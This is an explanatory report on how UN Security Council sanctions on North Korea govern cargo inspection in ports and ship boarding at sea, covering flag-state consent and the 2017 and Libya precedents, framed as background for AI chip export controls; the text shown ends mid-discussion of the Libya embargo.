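# Cargo inspection and ship interdiction under the UN sanctions on North Korea, and what they imply for AI chip smuggling

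## What the sanctions ban and who may stop a ship

Since October 2006, the UN Security Council has imposed a set of bans on trade, transport and finance involving North Korea (formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK). These sanctions aim to keep weapons and weapons technology out of the country and to cut the export income that helps pay for its nuclear and missile programmes. To enforce the bans, the Council first asked and later required states to inspect cargo going to and from North Korea. It has also set conditions for interdiction, which means stopping, searching or diverting a ship, aircraft or shipment suspected of carrying banned goods. Governments therefore have twenty years of experience in picking illegal North Korean shipments out of ordinary trade. They now face a related task with AI accelerators, processors for training and running AI models, which smugglers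 send through trading hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia to buyers who are not allowed to have them.

The sanctions grew out of North Korea's departure from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would withdraw, the first state to do so. *Introductory Note to the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1874* (Joyner, 2009) points out that this freed it from the treaty's rule against building a bomb. It tested one on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1718, in which it determined that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2006). The Council adopted resolution 1874 after a second test in May 2009, and added further measures in 2013, 2016 and 2017. Because North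 Korea has left the treaty, the legal case against its weapons programme rests mainly on the Council's own decisions. The programme has continued despite the sanctions. In April 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency put the arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads, according to *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

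### The banned goods

The first list covered heavy weapons such as warships, artillery and missiles, items useful for weapons of mass destruction, and luxury goods. In 2009 the Council extended the arms ban to almost all weapons. In March 2016, that year's first resolution extended the bans to North Korea's minerals, including coal, iron, gold and rare earths, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). In 2017 the Council added seafood, textiles, farm products and other goods. The later bans target revenue more than weapons, and they changed what an inspector has to look for from a crate of parts to a whole shipload.

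The United Nations table of measures now covers trade in both directions. States must keep the following out of North Korea:

- all arms, small arms included, and listed items for nuclear, missile and other weapons programmes;
- luxury goods;
- industrial machinery, vehicles, iron, steel and other metals;
- natural gas liquids, condensates, and aviation and rocket fuel;
- new helicopters, and ships whether new or used.

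States may supply North Korea with no more than 500,000 barrels of refined oil products and 4 million barrels (or 525,000 tons) of crude each year. The sanctions ban North Korea from selling, and anyone from buying from it, arms, coal, iron, gold, silver, copper, nickel, zinc, lead, rare earths, machinery, electrical equipment, textiles, seafood, food, stone, wood, ships and statues. A few of these bans have narrow exemptions. With limited exceptions, states must also stop their companies from insuring, crewing or chartering out ships for North Korea.

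What it takes to detect a violation depends on how the Security Council wrote the ban. A missile part bound for North Korea is illegal whoever carries it. Diesel is legal until the year's total passes the cap, so inspecting one tanker can't show whether its cargo breaks the rule unless someone has counted the year's earlier deliveries. The "catch-all" clauses require states to block any item, listed or not, if they determine that it could contribute to North Korea's weapons programmes or to the operational strength of its armed forces. An industrial pump may therefore be lawful for one buyer and forbidden for another, and an inspector who finds one learns little without paperwork or a tip showing where it is going.

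Each state must prevent the supply of banned goods to North Korea through its territory, by its nationals, or on ships and aircraft that fly its flag. Several governments can therefore be responsible for the same smuggling voyage, and each can hope that another will deal with it.

### How a resolution binds

The Council has no customs officers or navy, so it relies on those of member states. Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter gives it the power to oblige states to act. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, which is why resolution 1718 contains the finding about a clear threat. Article 41 then allows measures without armed force, such as cutting trade or sea and air links. Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces, including a blockade, but only if the Council considers that Article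 41 measures would be inadequate or have proved so. Articles 48 and 49 oblige member states to carry out the Council's decisions and to help one another do so.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874 (2009)*, like its 2006 resolution on North Korea, states in its preamble that the Council is acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and taking measures under Article 41. The Council chose Article 41 deliberately, and some members made it a condition of their support. According to the UN's official meeting summary, *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms* (2009), China's representative said after the 2009 vote that countries should inspect only with reasonable grounds and sufficient evidence, and that force or the threat of force was out of the question in any circumstances. If a suspect freighter refuses inspection, these resolutions do not give a naval captain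 the right to board it by force.

The opening verb of each paragraph in a resolution largely determines whether states must obey it. "Decides" creates a duty, and Joyner describes it as the Council's most binding language. "Calls upon" is usually read as an appeal that a state can decline without breaking the law. Resolution 1874 uses both. Paragraph 11 "Calls upon all States to inspect" suspicious cargo on their territory. Paragraph 17 "Decides that Member States shall prohibit" the refuelling of North Korean ships that they have reasonable grounds to believe are carrying banned items. So in 2009 a government could lawfully leave a suspicious container unopened, but it had to stop local companies from refuelling the ship that brought it.

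In a third paragraph, the Council decided that states must seize and dispose of banned items, but only those identified in an inspection. Since inspection was voluntary, a state that chose not to inspect had no duty to seize. The Council narrowed this gap in 2016 by requiring states to inspect cargo in their own territory, but it still only "calls upon" them to board ships on the high seas.

The verb alone does not always show whether a measure is binding. Article 41 says the Council may "call upon" members to apply measures it has decided on, so the phrase can accompany an obligation and has to be read with the rest of its paragraph. Binding language also does not guarantee that states will act. Joyner argued in 2009 that the Council had lost credibility by repeatedly giving orders on North Korea and Iran that it could not enforce, partly because the states that had to carry them out had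 political and security limits of their own. The Council made its toughest demands after he wrote, but it is still true that a binding paragraph gives other governments little more than grounds to complain when a state does nothing.

### The Committee and the Panel of Experts

When the Council imposed the first sanctions, it created the 1718 Committee to administer them. All fifteen Council members sit on it. The Committee puts people, companies and ships on the sanctions list, rules on exemption requests, asks governments what they have done to apply the measures, and reports to the Council every 90 days. States that inspect or seize cargo must report to the Committee.

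The Committee works by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* (2018), a written proposal passes if no member objects within five working days, but any member may place a hold on it, normally for up to six months, with a possible three-month extension. One government can therefore delay the listing of a ship for nine months, or block it by objecting.

The Committee still functions, though not smoothly. In August 2026 it had no chair because Council members could not agree on how to divide the leadership of their committees. In November it nonetheless amended one entry on its sanctions list, according to a UN notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

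A separate body, the Panel of Experts, handled investigations. The Council set it up through resolution 1874, at first as a group of up to seven specialists. They gathered information from governments, UN bodies and others, examined cases of non-compliance, and recommended improvements. They had no power to board a ship or open a container, so they relied on what states chose to show them and on other sources. They issued two reports a year, the last on 7 March 2024, according to the record of a later Council meeting, the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025). Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate, which ended on 30 April 2024, and eleven states have since formed their own monitoring team. The bans and the duties to inspect still apply, but the UN no longer has a body whose full-time job is to find out whether anyone observes them.

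### Who has authority over a ship

When the Security Council called for inspections in 2009, it said states should carry them out under their national law and consistently with international law. Who may stop a ship therefore depends largely on older, general rules. Most of these are in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which divides the sea into zones. A coastal state generally has less power over a ship the farther the ship is from shore.

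A state's power over a ship is greatest in port. Ports lie in the state's internal waters, on the landward side of the baseline (usually the low-water line) from which it measures its other zones, and it is as sovereign there as on land. Its officials can open containers, question the crew and hold a ship of any flag if national law gives them the power. They can also act before the ship arrives, since Article 25 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a state to take the necessary steps against a ship heading for port in breach of the conditions of entry.

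The territorial sea is a belt of up to 12 nautical miles from the baseline. The coastal state is sovereign here too, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them sail through without stopping so long as they do not harm the state's peace, good order or security. Article 19 of the United Nations convention lists activities that make passage non-innocent, including threats of force, spying, and loading or unloading goods in breach of customs law. Carrying forbidden goods past the coast is not on the list. A government might argue that missile parts in the hold threaten its security under the article's general wording, but Article 24 makes that argument harder because it forbids coastal states to discriminate against ships carrying cargo to, from or on behalf of any particular country.

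A coastal state is similarly restricted in investigating crimes on board a passing ship. Under Article 27, it should not make arrests or investigate a crime committed during the passage unless the consequences reach its territory, the crime disturbs its peace, the ship's master or flag state asks for help, or the case concerns drug trafficking. It has more freedom to act against a ship that has just left one of its ports, so a smuggler's freighter is much safer sailing past a country than stopping there.

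Beyond the territorial sea is a narrow contiguous zone, where the coastal state has limited powers to protect its customs laws, and then the exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the baseline. In the exclusive economic zone, the coastal state has rights over fish, oil, wind power and other resources, but no general right to police trade. Article 58 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also applies the high-seas rules on ships there, as far as they are compatible with the coastal state's rights. This matters off Korea because the surrounding seas are narrow, so exclusive economic zones cover nearly all the water beyond the territorial seas.

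Under Article 92, a ship on the high seas sails under the flag of one state, the country where it is registered, and only that state has jurisdiction over it, apart from exceptional cases that treaties expressly provide for. The flag state must keep a register, exercise real control over its ships, and investigate when another government reports that it has failed to do so. The other government cannot step in itself, however weak the flag state's control. An owner's choice of flag therefore determines which government's permission other states need to stop the ship.

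Article 110 contains the exceptions. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship without permission if it has reasonable ground to suspect one of five things:

- piracy;
- slave trading;
- unauthorised broadcasting, where the warship's own state has jurisdiction over the offence;
- that the ship has no nationality;
- that the ship, whatever flag it shows, really has the same nationality as the warship.

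Neither smuggling nor carrying weapons is among the grounds for boarding. The warship first sends a boat under an officer to check the ship's papers, and searches further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation for any loss. Article 105 of the convention allows any state to seize a pirate ship, but there is no matching provision for ships without nationality, so the right to board one does not clearly include a right to seize it.

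The fourth ground matters most for sanctions work. A ship that sails under two flags and switches between them as convenient can claim neither, and other states may treat it as having no nationality. The *Convention on the High Seas* (1958) already contained this rule. Smugglers who disguise a ship's identity may therefore remove the protection that honest registration would have given it.

If a foreign ship breaks a coastal state's laws within that state's waters, the state's government vessels may also chase it onto the high seas and arrest it there. They must first signal it to stop, from close enough for it to see or hear the signal, and the chase must be uninterrupted. This right of hot pursuit ends when the ship enters the territorial sea of its own country or of a third state.

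A flag state keeps jurisdiction over its ships wherever they go, but it cannot send officers aboard in another country's port or territorial sea without that country's permission. The table shows the rules under ordinary law, before any Security Council resolution.

| Where the ship is | Who may act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Own port | The port state, against a ship of any flag | National law must give officials the power to search and hold |
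| Own territorial sea | The coastal state | Innocent passage; no discrimination by the origin or destination of cargo |
| High seas | The flag state | Other states need its consent, an Article 110 ground or a hot pursuit |
| Own-flagged ship, anywhere | The flag state | In foreign ports and territorial seas, boarding needs the local state's permission |

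## Inspecting cargo in ports, airports and free-trade zones

The Security Council's strictest inspection rules apply on a state's own territory, where its power is greatest. Between 2006 and 2016, the Council replaced a loose request for cooperation with a standing duty to inspect North Korean cargo, even when nobody suspects a violation. The duty has a serious practical weakness because officials can apply it only to cargo they know is North Korean, and smugglers work to hide that connection.

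### From a request to a duty

In 2006, paragraph 8(f) of resolution 1718 called upon states to take "cooperative action", including inspections of cargo going to and from North Korea, "as necessary" and in line with their own laws. It set no threshold of suspicion for an inspection and left each government to judge what was necessary. A commentary by RSIS (2006), a school of international studies in Singapore, predicted that the United States would organise the cooperation through the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of states with agreed principles for stopping and searching ships. China and South Korea did not belong to the group, so they would first have to be persuaded to take part or at least not to object.

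In 2009, paragraph 11 of resolution 1874 still asked rather than required states to inspect cargo, but it was more precise. It named seaports and airports, and it called for inspection when a state had information that gave reasonable grounds to believe the cargo contained banned items.

Inspection first became compulsory in March 2013, when paragraph 16 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2094 (2013)* said that all states "shall inspect" suspect cargo and dropped the earlier references to national laws. The resolution also extended the duty to cargo in transit and cargo brokered by North Koreans, so it could cover a crate travelling between two other countries if a North Korean agent had arranged the sale. However, the information behind the suspicion now had to be "credible", which made the trigger slightly narrower. A government that did not want to inspect could say that it had received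 no credible information, and other governments would have had trouble proving otherwise without revealing their intelligence.

The Council removed the need for suspicion in March 2016. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016) reproduces the text of resolution 2270. Paragraph 18 obliges states to inspect cargo in or passing through their territory, including airports, seaports and free-trade zones, which are areas where traders can store, repack and re-export goods with few customs formalities. Any one of these links to North Korea is enough:

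- the cargo comes from North Korea or is going there;
- North Koreans, people acting for them or companies they control have brokered or facilitated the shipment;
- a person or company on the UN sanctions list has done so;
- the cargo is travelling on a ship or aircraft that flies the North Korean flag.

Summaries of the resolution usually say that it covers "all" such cargo. Hugh Griffiths, who coordinated the Panel of Experts, described it that way in his *Written Statement* (2019) to the U.S. House of Representatives. The paragraph itself refers to "the cargo", whereas the 2013 text had "all cargo". "All" is still the better reading, because the paragraph sets no threshold of suspicion and gives the purpose of inspection as ensuring that no banned items get through. But a government that wanted to inspect less could argue that the change in wording permits it to check only a sample.

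In November 2016 the UN Security Council addressed some ways around the inspection duty. *Resolution 2321 (2016)* clarifies that travellers' hand luggage and checked bags count as cargo (paragraph 13), that the duty extends to rail and road (paragraph 21), and that "transit" includes passengers who change planes without passing through customs (paragraph 25). The Council worded these points as explanations of the existing rule, so a state could not claim that it had previously been free to ignore rail cargo or luggage.

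The rule on luggage addressed a route that smugglers had used. In 2015 a first secretary at the North Korean embassy in Bangladesh was caught bringing in 27 kilograms of gold via Singapore, probably to pay for a deal elsewhere, according to *The New UNSC Sanctions Resolution on North Korea*, an assessment by 38North, a website that specialises in the country. But the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids officials to open a diplomatic bag, and lets them search a diplomat's personal baggage only if they have serious grounds to think it contains forbidden goods. After the March 2016 vote, Britain's representative said that the new inspection rules were consistent with that convention, so officials still need grounds for suspicion before they search a diplomat's personal baggage.

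| Resolution and paragraph | Trigger | Cargo covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006), 8(f) | "As necessary" | To and from North Korea | Called upon |
| 1874 (2009), 11 | Information giving reasonable grounds to suspect banned items | To and from North Korea, in the state's territory, including seaports and airports | Called upon |
| 2094 (2013), 16 | Credible information giving reasonable grounds | Adds transit cargo and cargo that North Koreans brokered | Required |
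| 2270 (2016), 18 | A link to North Korea; no suspicion needed | Adds free-trade zones by name, cargo that listed persons brokered, and anything on North Korean-flagged ships and aircraft | Required |
| 2321 (2016), 13, 21 and 25 | As in 2270 | Clarifies that luggage, rail, road and airport transit are included | Required, as part of the 2270 duty |

### How an inspection works

An inspection normally starts with paperwork. The manifest lists everything a ship or aircraft is carrying. The bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for a shipment, names the sender, the recipient (or consignee) and the ports of loading and unloading. Customs officials check these papers for links to North Korea, such as a North Korean port, a company or ship on the sanctions list, or an address investigators have connected to a front company.

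North Korean traders falsify these papers. By May 2010, governments had notified the 1718 Committee of four cases of illegal North Korean arms exports since the previous year's resolution, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2010). The exporters had mislabelled containers, falsified manifests, altered the names of the original sender and the final recipient, and put several layers of intermediaries and shell companies between the two. This sample is small and includes only smugglers who failed, so others may have used better forgeries.

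The link to North Korea also gets harder to see with each change of ship. Officials at the first foreign port can see that the vessel has come from North Korea, but at the next port the container may arrive on a different carrier's ship with papers that show only the previous stop. The Panel therefore recommended extra vigilance at the first overseas port and a procedure to tell later transshipment ports where the cargo came from. It left the design to others but wanted to avoid overburdening shipping.

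If a cargo's papers leave doubt, officials can ask another government for information. For example, if the certificate of origin for a coal cargo looks wrong, the country named on it can check whether the ship ever loaded there. Under paragraph 10 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, a state that has information to suspect an illicit North Korean shipment may request maritime and shipping data from other states, including data that would show whether the goods are North Korean. The other states must respond "as promptly as possible" and "in an appropriate manner".

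The Council set no deadline and did not specify what an answer must contain. This is a problem for a port, because a waiting ship costs its owner money every day, and officials who get no answer will come under pressure to let it sail. The Council told the Committee to speed up these exchanges with the Panel's support, but the Panel has since closed.

Officials then decide how closely to look at the goods. They can stop at the documents, scan the container or open it.

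A document check compares the declared goods, route, weight and value with one another and with the list of bans. It takes little enough work to apply to every declared shipment. In December 2017 the Council made it easier by writing customs codes into several bans. The codes come from the Harmonized System, a classification maintained by the World Customs Organization. *Smart Language* (Takeuchi, 2020), by a former member of the Panel, reports that 211 countries and customs or economic unions use the system, and that it covers over 98 per cent of goods in international trade. Takeuchi found that before the Council added the codes, states had differed considerably over which goods the bans covered. For example, the Council gave no codes when it banned "rare earth minerals", and the set that the World Customs Organization recommended also included uranium and thorium ores and a heading that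 includes mercury.

The 2017 bans cover whole chapters of the classification, such as chapter 84 for machinery and chapter 85 for electrical equipment. A customs officer who sees a pump declared for North Korea no longer has to work out whether it has a military use, because the state must stop nearly all such machinery. Spare parts for the safe operation of North Korea's civilian passenger aircraft are exempt. The codes do not help, however, when an exporter declares a false description or destination.

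Scanners use X-rays or gamma rays to image the inside of a closed container. The image shows shapes and densities, so it can reveal machinery in a box declared as clothing. It can't show where a load of coal was mined or who will receive a pump.

Opening a container lets officials read nameplates and serial numbers and take samples. But workers have to unload and repack it, and it may take a specialist to recognise a missile part among ordinary industrial goods, so ports can inspect only a small share of containers this way.

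The best inspection method depends on the cargo. A shipload of coal is easy to recognize, but officials have to check the papers and the ship's past movements to find out where it came from. If a container holds a missile component, its papers are likely to look ordinary, and officials will probably have to open it.

The last step is to record the result and promptly send the Committee the report that resolution 1874 requires. In 2016 the Council extended the reporting rule to banned items that states find in the wider inspections under resolution 2270. A government can read that as excluding searches that find nothing, which would be practical, since reports on every routine check would overwhelm a small committee. But the Committee then hears mainly about successful inspections. Without a count of all inspections, no one can work out how often they find anything, or whether a country reports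 no seizures because no banned cargo passes through its ports or because its inspectors aren't looking.

### What states take "inspect" to mean

The resolutions order states to inspect cargo without defining "inspect". 38 North thought the Council had probably left the term vague on purpose, and predicted widespread confusion and very uneven practice. 38 North's *Further Shades of Grey* (2015) had already traced such vagueness to the need for wording that all the negotiating governments can accept, which leaves states room for interpretation when they apply a resolution. States cannot easily get a ruling afterwards because, as Takeuchi points out, the 1718 Committee has the same members as the Council, so a dispute over wording in one continues in the other.

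A government that wants to do as little as possible can argue that an official has inspected cargo after reading the manifest and confirming that the declared goods are legal. Paragraph 18 gives this argument some support, since it does not mention scanning or opening cargo and asks states to minimize the effect on humanitarian cargo. Customs services also clear most ordinary trade by checking documents alone.

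The objections seem stronger. Officials are supposed to ensure that no banned items pass, and they can't do that by reading papers that a smuggler has forged. The Council's rule on seizure refers to items that states have identified in inspections, which suggests that somebody has looked at the items. The duty also covers luggage, which normally has no bill of lading to check. This suggests that officials have to go beyond the papers when they have reason to doubt them, though not that they must open every box. Officials then choose which boxes to open by asking which papers look wrong, so the system again depends on suspicion, which it was meant to do without.

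Some governments passed the order on without instructions for carrying it out. In June 2016 the Philippine Bureau of Customs sent its port collectors a circular, *United Nations Security Council Res. No. 2270 (2016)* (2016), which attaches the resolution and restates paragraph 18 almost word for word. It does not explain how to recognise North Korean cargo or what to do with it. Its only deadline gives offices fifteen days to confirm that they have distributed the circular.

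The European Union wrote the universal inspection duty into its own rules and went somewhat further by requiring information, before arrival or departure, on goods aboard ships and aircraft that carry cargo to or from North Korea. This gives customs officers time to study the papers before the goods reach them, but it again depends on the carrier declaring the North Korean link.

Many governments have not reported on how they implement the sanctions. According to the UN Security Council (2018), the Committee had received 111 national reports on resolution 2270 and 102 on resolution 2321, from a UN membership of 193. By February 2020, the number for resolution 2270 had risen only to 114. Takeuchi considers this response high compared with other sanctions, since 29 states had reported on the measures for Yemen and 24 on those for South Sudan. However, the reports show only what governments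 say they do. Takeuchi found that states apply the measures in considerably different ways, and quotes an assessment by Eleanor Albert of the Council on Foreign Relations that national authorities often lack the resources to inspect shipments at ports of entry.

Money and political will both seem scarce. 38 North's *Paper Tigers* (2017), a commentary on that year's Panel report, argued that states would have to make a "qualitatively different level of effort" even to keep sensitive goods out of North Korea. The Panel repeated in 2017 that its earlier recommendations remained valid and that the Committee and states should reconsider them (*Report of the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, King's College London copy).

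States that neglect the duty face little risk of punishment, because the resolutions set no penalty for a port that fails to inspect. The United States created its own penalty in February 2016, with a sanctions law under which the Department of Homeland Security reports on foreign ports that do not screen North Korean cargo adequately. The United States must then examine traffic between those ports and its own territory more closely. 38 North doubted that Washington would name a Chinese port, because the extra checks could cause more trouble for the United States than for China.

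### Refusing entry, fuel or flight

The Council also gave states ways to act against a carrier before inspecting its cargo. Under paragraph 22 of resolution 2270, they must keep a ship out of their ports if they have information that gives reasonable grounds to believe that it contains banned cargo or that someone on the sanctions list owns or controls the ship. They may still admit it in an emergency, if it is returning to the port it came from, or for an inspection. The exception for inspections is important because a suspect ship that is turned away can take its cargo elsewhere, perhaps to a port with less careful inspectors. Griffiths told the House of Representatives that the resolution in effect shut about 30 North Korean ships out of foreign ports.

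The 2009 ban on providing fuel, supplies and other services to suspect North Korean ships can give a captain a reason to accept an inspection. The ban has an exception for humanitarian needs, and it lifts once officials have inspected the cargo and, where necessary, seized and disposed of it. A ship that needs fuel to get home therefore has to submit to a search or find another supplier.

This pressure has limits. The paragraph applies to "DPRK vessels" but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether it covers only ships with a North Korean flag or also ships that North Koreans secretly own. The paragraph also does not clearly cover a foreign ship carrying North Korean goods. The pressure matters most on long voyages, since a freighter crossing to a nearby Chinese port can carry enough fuel for the return trip.

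Aircraft are harder to inspect because they can fly over the countries that might search them. In 2013 the Council only called upon states to refuse take-off, landing and overflight to planes suspected of carrying banned goods. Paragraph 21 of resolution 2270 made refusal compulsory, except for emergency landings, when a state has information giving it reasonable grounds to believe that a plane is carrying such goods. The state may still allow overflight on condition that the plane lands for inspection. The Council also called upon states to consider known risk factors when deciding on overflight requests.

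States must also inspect cargo on North Korean-flagged aircraft, such as those of the country's airline, Air Koryo, even if they have no reason to suspect a violation. Resolution 2321 stresses that this applies whenever such a plane lands in or takes off from the state's territory.

Neither rule helps if the flight is direct and the receiving country does not want to inspect the cargo. The UN Panel of Experts identified this gap in 2010, along with the difficulty of inspecting cargo on a plane in transit. It suggested that states monitor traffic to and from Pyongyang's airport and require a cargo declaration before allowing an overflight. 38 North noted in 2016 that most of Air Koryo's commercial flights went to China, which had not traditionally cooperated in checking them. The airline's chartered planes usually flew to friendly countries that had little regard for the sanctions.

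The rules on aviation fuel have a related gap. Resolution 2270 bans the supply of such fuel to North Korea but lets foreign airports refuel a civilian passenger plane for its flight there and back. A North Korean airline could fill its tanks abroad and keep the unused fuel at home. In November 2016 the Council called upon states to make sure that North Korean passenger planes received only the fuel needed for the flight, plus a normal safety margin.

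### The case for inspecting everything

Universal inspection has a clear diplomatic advantage. Under the old rule, officials who opened a container were in effect accusing someone of smuggling. They needed evidence, and if they found nothing, they could expect a complaint from the owner or the owner's government. Under paragraph 18, they can say that the Council requires them to inspect any cargo with a North Korean link. Governments reluctant to offend Pyongyang or Beijing can comply without claiming to know anything about a particular container.

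The rule also means that a government can no longer justify leaving a known North Korean shipment alone by saying it had no credible information. King's College London's *New UN and US sanctions on North Korea* (2016) called the new requirement the most important of that year's measures and predicted that it would greatly constrain illicit trade if states enforced it properly. Senegal's representative told the Council that states had to inspect all goods bound for North Korea to pressure its government.

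One objection to inspections is the work they require. 38 North warned that, on the strictest reading of "inspect", ports with a lot of North Korean trade would face major burdens. King's College London expected the heaviest load to fall on China, and thought that customs offices in the border cities of Dandong and Dalian would need help to build capacity. Inspections also delay lawful goods. Food aid and medical supplies are usually declared accurately, which makes them easy to find and hold up, and the Council's request to spare humanitarian cargo only partly solves this problem.

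The strongest objection is that smugglers can avoid inspection by relabelling cargo. Under the 2013 rule, officials had to inspect cargo only if they knew it was linked to North Korea and had grounds to suspect its contents. The 2016 rule dropped the need for suspicion, but officials still have to learn of the link, and a smuggler can hide it by declaring another country as the origin or destination. 38 North expected goods falsely declared as Chinese to escape most screening elsewhere. Brokered cargo is even harder to identify, because it may never come near North Korea and its papers may not show that a North Korean arranged it.

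Relabelling, though, requires a cooperative company, false papers and perhaps an extra voyage, and each new helper may talk or make a mistake. 38 North made a similar point about the sanctions in general, that evading them uses up time, energy and resources, which North Korea has in limited supply. Universal inspection can therefore hinder smuggling even when it finds nothing, but a list of seizures cannot measure that effect.

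On balance the duty seems worth having, mainly at the few places where North Korean goods first enter another country. Officials at a border crossing in Dandong or beside an Air Koryo plane already know that the cargo is North Korean, so they can inspect it without first investigating its origin. Most of those places are in China, and 38 North rated the chances of full Chinese compliance as very low. Once a container has passed through China under a false declaration, officials at the next port have no visible reason to apply paragraph 18, and they will usually need a tip or a suspicious document before they look, much as they did under the 2009 resolution.

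## Asking the flag state and boarding at sea

On the high seas, a warship normally needs the flag state's permission to board a foreign ship. The UN Security Council kept that rule in 2009, when it first dealt with North Korean cargo at sea. Paragraph 12 of resolution 1874 calls upon states to inspect suspect ships "with the consent of the flag State", and paragraph 13 sets out what the flag state must do if it refuses. Paragraphs 7 to 10 of *Resolution 2375 (2017)* added penalties for refusal.

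### From suspicion to deregistration

A government that wants to stop a ship under these resolutions goes through the following steps:

1. Gather reasonable grounds. The government needs information suggesting that the cargo includes banned items. A general suspicion of the ship or its owner is not enough.
2. Verify the registration. The government asks the country whose flag the ship shows whether the ship is really on its register. The resolutions don't mention this step, but without it the request for consent may go to the wrong country.
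3. Ask the flag state for consent to board.
4. If it agrees, board and inspect. Only warships and clearly marked government ships or aircraft may do this, and they may not inspect ships with sovereign immunity, such as another state's naval vessels.
5. If it refuses, the flag state must direct the ship to "an appropriate and convenient port", where local officials inspect the cargo.
6. If the flag state neither consents nor sends the ship to port, or if the ship disobeys the flag state, report the case to the 1718 Committee. The Committee must then consider putting the ship on the sanctions list.
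7. If the Committee lists the ship, the flag state must deregister it immediately.

The Council only "calls upon" states to inspect at sea, but it "decides" that any flag state refusing this must send the ship to port for inspection. A flag state can therefore choose where the inspection happens but has no right to prevent it. The port rule sets no deadline and does not say who judges whether a port is appropriate, so a flag state could pick a distant port, or one whose officials are unlikely to inspect the ship carefully.

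The 2009 resolution also attached no consequence to a flag state's refusal to cooperate, beyond requiring the other government to report it, and did not mention a ship's master who ignores the flag state's orders. The 2017 resolution covers both cases. It also calls for the Committee to publish information regularly about the ships and flag states involved, which could embarrass a registry that sells its flag to foreign owners and depends on its reputation with insurers and ports.

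These penalties come too late to stop the voyage that prompted them. The Committee only has to "consider" a listing, and any member can block it. The objection period of five working days alone would give a freighter making 10 knots time to travel well over 1,000 nautical miles and unload.

A listing can still make the ship's next voyage harder, because it can bring an asset freeze and a ban from foreign ports. If the flag state deregisters the ship and no other state registers it, the ship has no nationality, and any warship may board it without asking for consent, even if the original flag state had refused. This does not work against ships under North Korea's own flag, because North Korea is unlikely to deregister a ship for carrying North Korean cargo.

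Paragraph 12 of resolution 2375 limits the procedure to North Korea, leaves rights under the law of the sea convention unchanged in other situations, and states that the resolution does not establish customary international law. Customary law binds states without a treaty, and it forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires or allows it. Without these limits, a government might cite frequent stops under the North Korea resolutions as proof of a wider right to stop smugglers. States could still create a new custom through what they do elsewhere, but they could not cite this resolution as evidence for it. A navy that wanted to stop a foreign ship carrying smuggled AI chips would need some other legal ground.

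### The boarding power the United States wanted

The United States had asked for much more in a draft it sent the other Council members on 6 September 2017, three days after North Korea's sixth nuclear test. Under paragraph 7 of the *Draft DPRK Resolution* (2017), the Committee could have listed ships for "non-consensual inspections". Any state could then have stopped those ships, as well as ships already under a UN asset freeze, on the high seas and ordered them into port. It could have used "all necessary measures", the UN's usual phrase for permission to use force. According to the Associated Press (2017), the draft identified nine cargo ships that had already broken the sanctions and would have been open to inspection.

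The preamble of the American draft invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter but left out the usual reference to Article 41, which covers measures without armed force. The draft also set a different condition for boarding. A navy would have needed no information about the cargo, only that the Committee had listed the ship. Governments would not have had to reveal intelligence, but the power would have been useless against a smuggler's ship that the Committee had not yet listed.

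Negotiators removed the power to board ships without the flag state's consent from the American draft during five days of talks. Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2017) describes concern among "a number of Council members" about this power and about the possible use of force. The version put to the vote on 11 September required consent and dropped "all necessary measures". In exchange, it added the new penalties for refusal and a ban on ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean-flagged vessels. The sentence on customary law was also new. The American draft had limited the boarding power to North Korea but had not mentioned customary law.

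Security Council Report does not name the members who objected, but China and Russia were still negotiating the text with the United States on the day of the vote, and both had well-known reasons to oppose forcible boarding. Valencia (2009), in *UNSC Anti-North Korea Resolution a Recipe for Conflict?*, wrote that they had resisted it in the 2009 talks because they did not want to encourage American military operations in their waters, feared a violent North Korean response, and expected the United States to decide alone which ships to stop. China also has a broader legal concern. The United Nations' *Security Council Reauthorizes Member States to Inspect Vessels* (2017) records its representative saying, in a June 2017 debate on Libya, that ship inspections should not affect the jurisdiction of flag states.

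A 2017 commentary in The Diplomat accused the United States of trying to legalise what would otherwise be an act of war, at the expense of the freedom of navigation it insists on itself. The worry about the precedent this would set is reasonable, but the legal accusation seems overstated. The UN Charter lets the Security Council authorise force at sea, and a year earlier the Council had approved inspections off Libya that could go ahead without the flag state's consent.

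### How the Libya embargo dealt with consent

The UN Security Council banned arms shipments to and from Libya in 2011. On 14 June 2016 it unanimously adopted *Resolution 2292 (2016)*, which allowed states to inspect ships on the high seas off Libya if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of that ban. Paragraph 3 of the British draft that became the resolution (UN Security Council, *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2016) required states to first make "good-faith efforts" to obtain the flag state's consent. They could then use "all measures commensurate to the specific circumstances" to inspect the ship, seize any arms and divert the ship to a port.

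A navy therefore had to ask for the flag state's consent, but the text did not require it to get that consent, or specify what should happen after a clear refusal. The more natural reading is that a navy could board after a genuine request, whatever the answer. Otherwise the authorisation would be almost pointless, because a navy with consent can board without it. The other reading is that a refusal ends the matter, since the resolution reaffirms the flag state's jurisdiction.

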